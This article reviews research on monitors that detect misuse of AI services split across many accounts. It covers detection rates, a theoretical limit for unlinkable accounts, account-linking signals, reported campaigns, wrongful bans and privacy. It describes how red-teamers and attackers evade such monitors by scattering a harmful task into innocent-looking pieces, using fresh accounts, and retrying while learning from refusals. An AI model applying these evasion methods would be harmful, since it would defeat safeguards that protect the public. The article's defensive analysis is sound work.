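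This design uses similarity only to group requests, whereas Blacklight rejects a query for similarity alone. A thousand customers who ask the same innocent question should therefore not set off the monitor. The design is also fast, because it compares a new request with the centres of the groups instead of with every earlier request. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor.

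Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks among harmless conversations about coding and web browsing, and repeated the test five times with new harmless conversations. They used either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each hostile one, so about 9% or 1% of the traffic was hostile. They counted an attack as caught if the service refused any of its harmful requests. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the service refused something.

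| Harmless conversations per hostile one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Grouping therefore helped, but the false positive rates are high for a large service. At a rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse something in 14,700 of them.

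Counting one refusal as a success is also generous, because the attacker may reword the request and continue. The paper reports that the new monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier. Part of this gain comes from its higher detection rate, because the calculation treats missed attacks as caught only at the end.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and groups. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. Renaming files or changing their vocabulary let them scatter one attack over several groups and delay the review, so Brown and colleagues had the monitor consider several related groups at once.

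This exercise also included the closest example of a search for a classifier's errors. People looking for a working jailbreak tried variants of the same text, often under different user names. The monitor flagged them more often as related attempts accumulated across sessions, even though its developers had designed it for split tasks. An adaptive search can therefore leave a trace across accounts when the attacker reuses material. But the paper doesn't give a false positive rate for this exercise, so it isn't clear how many legitimate users the monitor would have stopped at the same settings.

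### When nothing links the accounts

A more careful attacker can use accounts that share no visible connection. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates what the best possible monitor could achieve in that case.

Suppose three new accounts each ask for a different piece of ordinary code, and the three pieces together make a harmful program. The accounts may belong to three students who have never met, or to one attacker. If the requests, times and account details are identical in both cases, every monitor has to treat them the same way, because the record doesn't show who receives the answers. A more capable language model wouldn't help, since it would have the same record to work from.

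The monitor can still prevent the attack by refusing one of the necessary pieces to everyone. The cheapest piece to refuse is the one that the fewest legitimate users want. Let D be the number of legitimate requests for that piece, added up over all the harmful tasks the provider wants to prevent. If the attacker gets one attempt and the monitor wrongly blocks B legitimate requests on average, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee for every task is

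attack success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D)

For three tasks whose least popular pieces attract 10, 20 and 30 legitimate requests, D is 60. If a provider were willing to block 15 of those requests, the attacker would still have a 75% chance of success.

Sun and colleagues applied this formula to 91 synthetic programming tasks made up of 365 pieces, with 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces. D was 1,998, so preventing every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of the legitimate requests. If the provider accepts blocking only 1% of them, or about 114, the formula gives an attack success rate of 94%.

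Monitoring works better if legitimate requests come from established accounts and the attacker's come from new ones, because the monitor can then concentrate on new accounts. In the most favourable arrangement, a monitor that blocked about 0.8% of legitimate requests stopped every attack limited to one attempt. But the attacker's success rate rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with 16.

Repeated attempts help an attacker because each refusal blocks only one request. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of getting through, at least one of ten succeeds 97% of the time. An attacker can also learn from refusals which kinds of request get through, much as the OARS attack does with images. In simulations, an attacker who learned this way succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach.

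The researchers also tested ten policies, including no defence. They counted a policy as usable only if it blocked at most 1% of legitimate requests for the same pieces and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. The table shows selected results for attackers with one attempt, along with a reference case in which the monitor knows who receives each answer.

| Policy | Attack success rate | Legitimate requests for the same pieces blocked |
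|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Version of Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact record of pieces given to all accounts together | 0% | 22.3% |
| Exact record for each account, attacker uses new accounts | 100% | 0% |
| Monitor that knows who receives each answer | 0% | 0% |

A record can be too narrow to catch the attack or so broad that it combines unrelated people. On task types new to the defences, with many legitimate requests for the same pieces, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt under every policy within the limits, and all succeeded with two attempts.

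The poor result for the version of Brown and colleagues' monitor is compatible with their findings, because Brown and colleagues accepted more false positives and used general coding and browsing as their harmless traffic. They did not deliberately include people who wanted the same pieces as the attacker. In one of the easiest tests by Sun and colleagues, which had only one such legitimate request for each attack request, a usable policy reduced the attacker's first-attempt success to 40%, but five attempts raised it back to 84%. Nobody outside the providers knows how much legitimate traffic overlaps with attack requests in practice.

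This limit probably matters less for a search for a classifier's errors. Such a search needs small variations on one image or message, which few legitimate users would send, so the queries help link the accounts. The limit matters more for widely used templates, or when the attacker varies the queries enough that they look unrelated.

### Signals that link accounts

Providers can get around the limit by using information that doesn't come from the requests. Sun and colleagues' examples include payment, reputation and reliable identity checks. They also list timing and routing information, which a provider may already have but an attacker can hide. Each kind of signal can also connect innocent people.

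| Signal | Possible sign of one controller | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Several accounts use the same card | An employer pays for its staff |
| Network | Several accounts connect from the same address | Students use one university network |
| Timing | Accounts become active in the same bursts | A class starts an assignment |
| Content | Accounts send closely related requests | Customers use the same template |

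Even rare coincidences add up, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts:

pairs = N(N − 1)/2

A service with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs of accounts. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of matching on some signal, the provider would find about 500,000 false links. Requiring a match on a second, independent signal with the same odds would reduce the expected number to 0.5. But real signals are rarely independent. Students on the same course may share a network, a timetable and an assignment, so they could match on all three.

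An attacker can change most of these signals at some expense. Brown and colleagues (2025) note that each new account may need a different means of payment or verification, and that frequent switching may itself look unusual. They suggest that providers could eventually use the identity checks that banks already do. How much this deters an attacker depends on the price of a ready-made account.

### Campaigns that providers have reported

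Providers report finding and closing coordinated accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets. The attackers' software split the campaign into tasks that looked like ordinary defensive work. Brown and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

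Anthropic also banned the accounts involved. Brown and colleagues (2025) cite this as evidence that enforcement against accounts is feasible, but note that Anthropic did not specify how the attackers had spread their activity across identities. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well a provider can find accounts that share no payment details or network.

Model extraction campaigns involve far more traffic. Anthropic calls the technique distillation, and developers commonly use it on their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it on Claude without permission. It reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

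That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. A customer who sends 20 messages a day would reach that number in just over a month, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary on volume alone. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* describes the accounts as organised in clusters. Anthropic also says the campaigns violated its regional restrictions, which suggests that its evidence included location.

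Outsiders can't verify these numbers, because the payment records, network addresses and conversations behind them belong to Anthropic. The press coverage repeats Anthropic's figures without confirming them independently. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributes the accusations to the company, and TechInformed reports that none of the three accused companies had responded publicly when it published. Just Security gives the number of accounts as "more than 24,000", where Anthropic wrote "approximately".

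Just Security also reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. This accusation comes from a second provider, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's count.

The number of accounts discovered does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many others the provider missed. A campaign of 16 million exchanges is also much easier to find than a search for a classifier's errors. The search that defeated Blacklight on CIFAR-10 used 1,540 queries, about one ten-thousandth as many.

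### Wrongful bans and appeals

Closing a group of linked accounts can harm people who did nothing suspicious. If 1% of the accounts in a group of 24,000 belonged to unrelated customers, 240 customers would lose access. None of the four studies measured how often this happens. The 2025 benchmark comes closest, because it classifies whole users, but its users are simulated.

The studies suggest that people who work in computer security would be among those at risk of being wrongly flagged. According to the language model's instructions in the 2026 monitor, the policy can block legitimate defensive work. A monitor that searches for related activity would be especially likely to flag students who practise the same exercise from separate accounts.

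Monitoring can also wrongly flag victims of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Pramod and colleagues included harmless transcripts in which the agent read such an instruction and ignored it. A Gemma 4 monitor that rated the whole conversation gave 63% of these transcripts the highest possible suspicion score. A provider that banned accounts on that basis would punish the attacker's targets. When the monitor rated only the agent's actions, its AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.985.

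Monitors also flagged conversations in which no harm took place. The researchers made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. On nine of the ten models tested, the monitor that rated the whole conversation flagged 82% to 99% of these versions. Some of those users may deserve attention for what they requested, but a provider that counts such flags towards a ban should know that its model had refused.

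An appeal is hard to judge when it depends on links between accounts. A reviewer who reads only the appellant's conversations will find harmless requests whether the person is innocent or took part in an attack split across accounts. The decisive evidence is in the other accounts, and the provider can't disclose it without revealing other customers' conversations or how it links accounts. The appellant may have to offer outside evidence, such as proof of identity or confirmation from an employer.

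Successful appeals can also help the provider identify wrongful bans. Sun and colleagues point out that a refusal alone doesn't show whether the monitor stopped an attacker or a legitimate user. The number of successful appeals would still be an imperfect measure of wrongful bans, because some innocent customers never appeal and some attackers may win appeals.

### What linking accounts means for privacy

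Pramod and colleagues describe monitors as surveillance of users. Linking accounts extends that surveillance, because the provider uses one customer's conversations to judge another's. The 2026 monitor keeps excerpts of suspicious transcripts and gives them to a language model when a related request arrives from someone else. Those excerpts reveal far more than Blacklight's image hashes, and a provider that has promised not to retain a customer's content couldn't keep them without breaking that promise.

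Anthropic's Clio, a 2024 system that its developers present as protecting privacy, groups conversations to find patterns of use, including coordinated abuse. According to a 2025 paper by Brown and colleagues, Clio's developers published no quantitative evaluation of it, so outsiders can't tell how much abuse it finds.

Stronger identity checks would reduce the need to infer links between accounts from conversations, but users would lose some anonymity, and people without the required documents could lose access. Privacy-preserving credentials, which Sun and colleagues list as a possible remedy, might let users prove that they hold only one account without revealing who they are.
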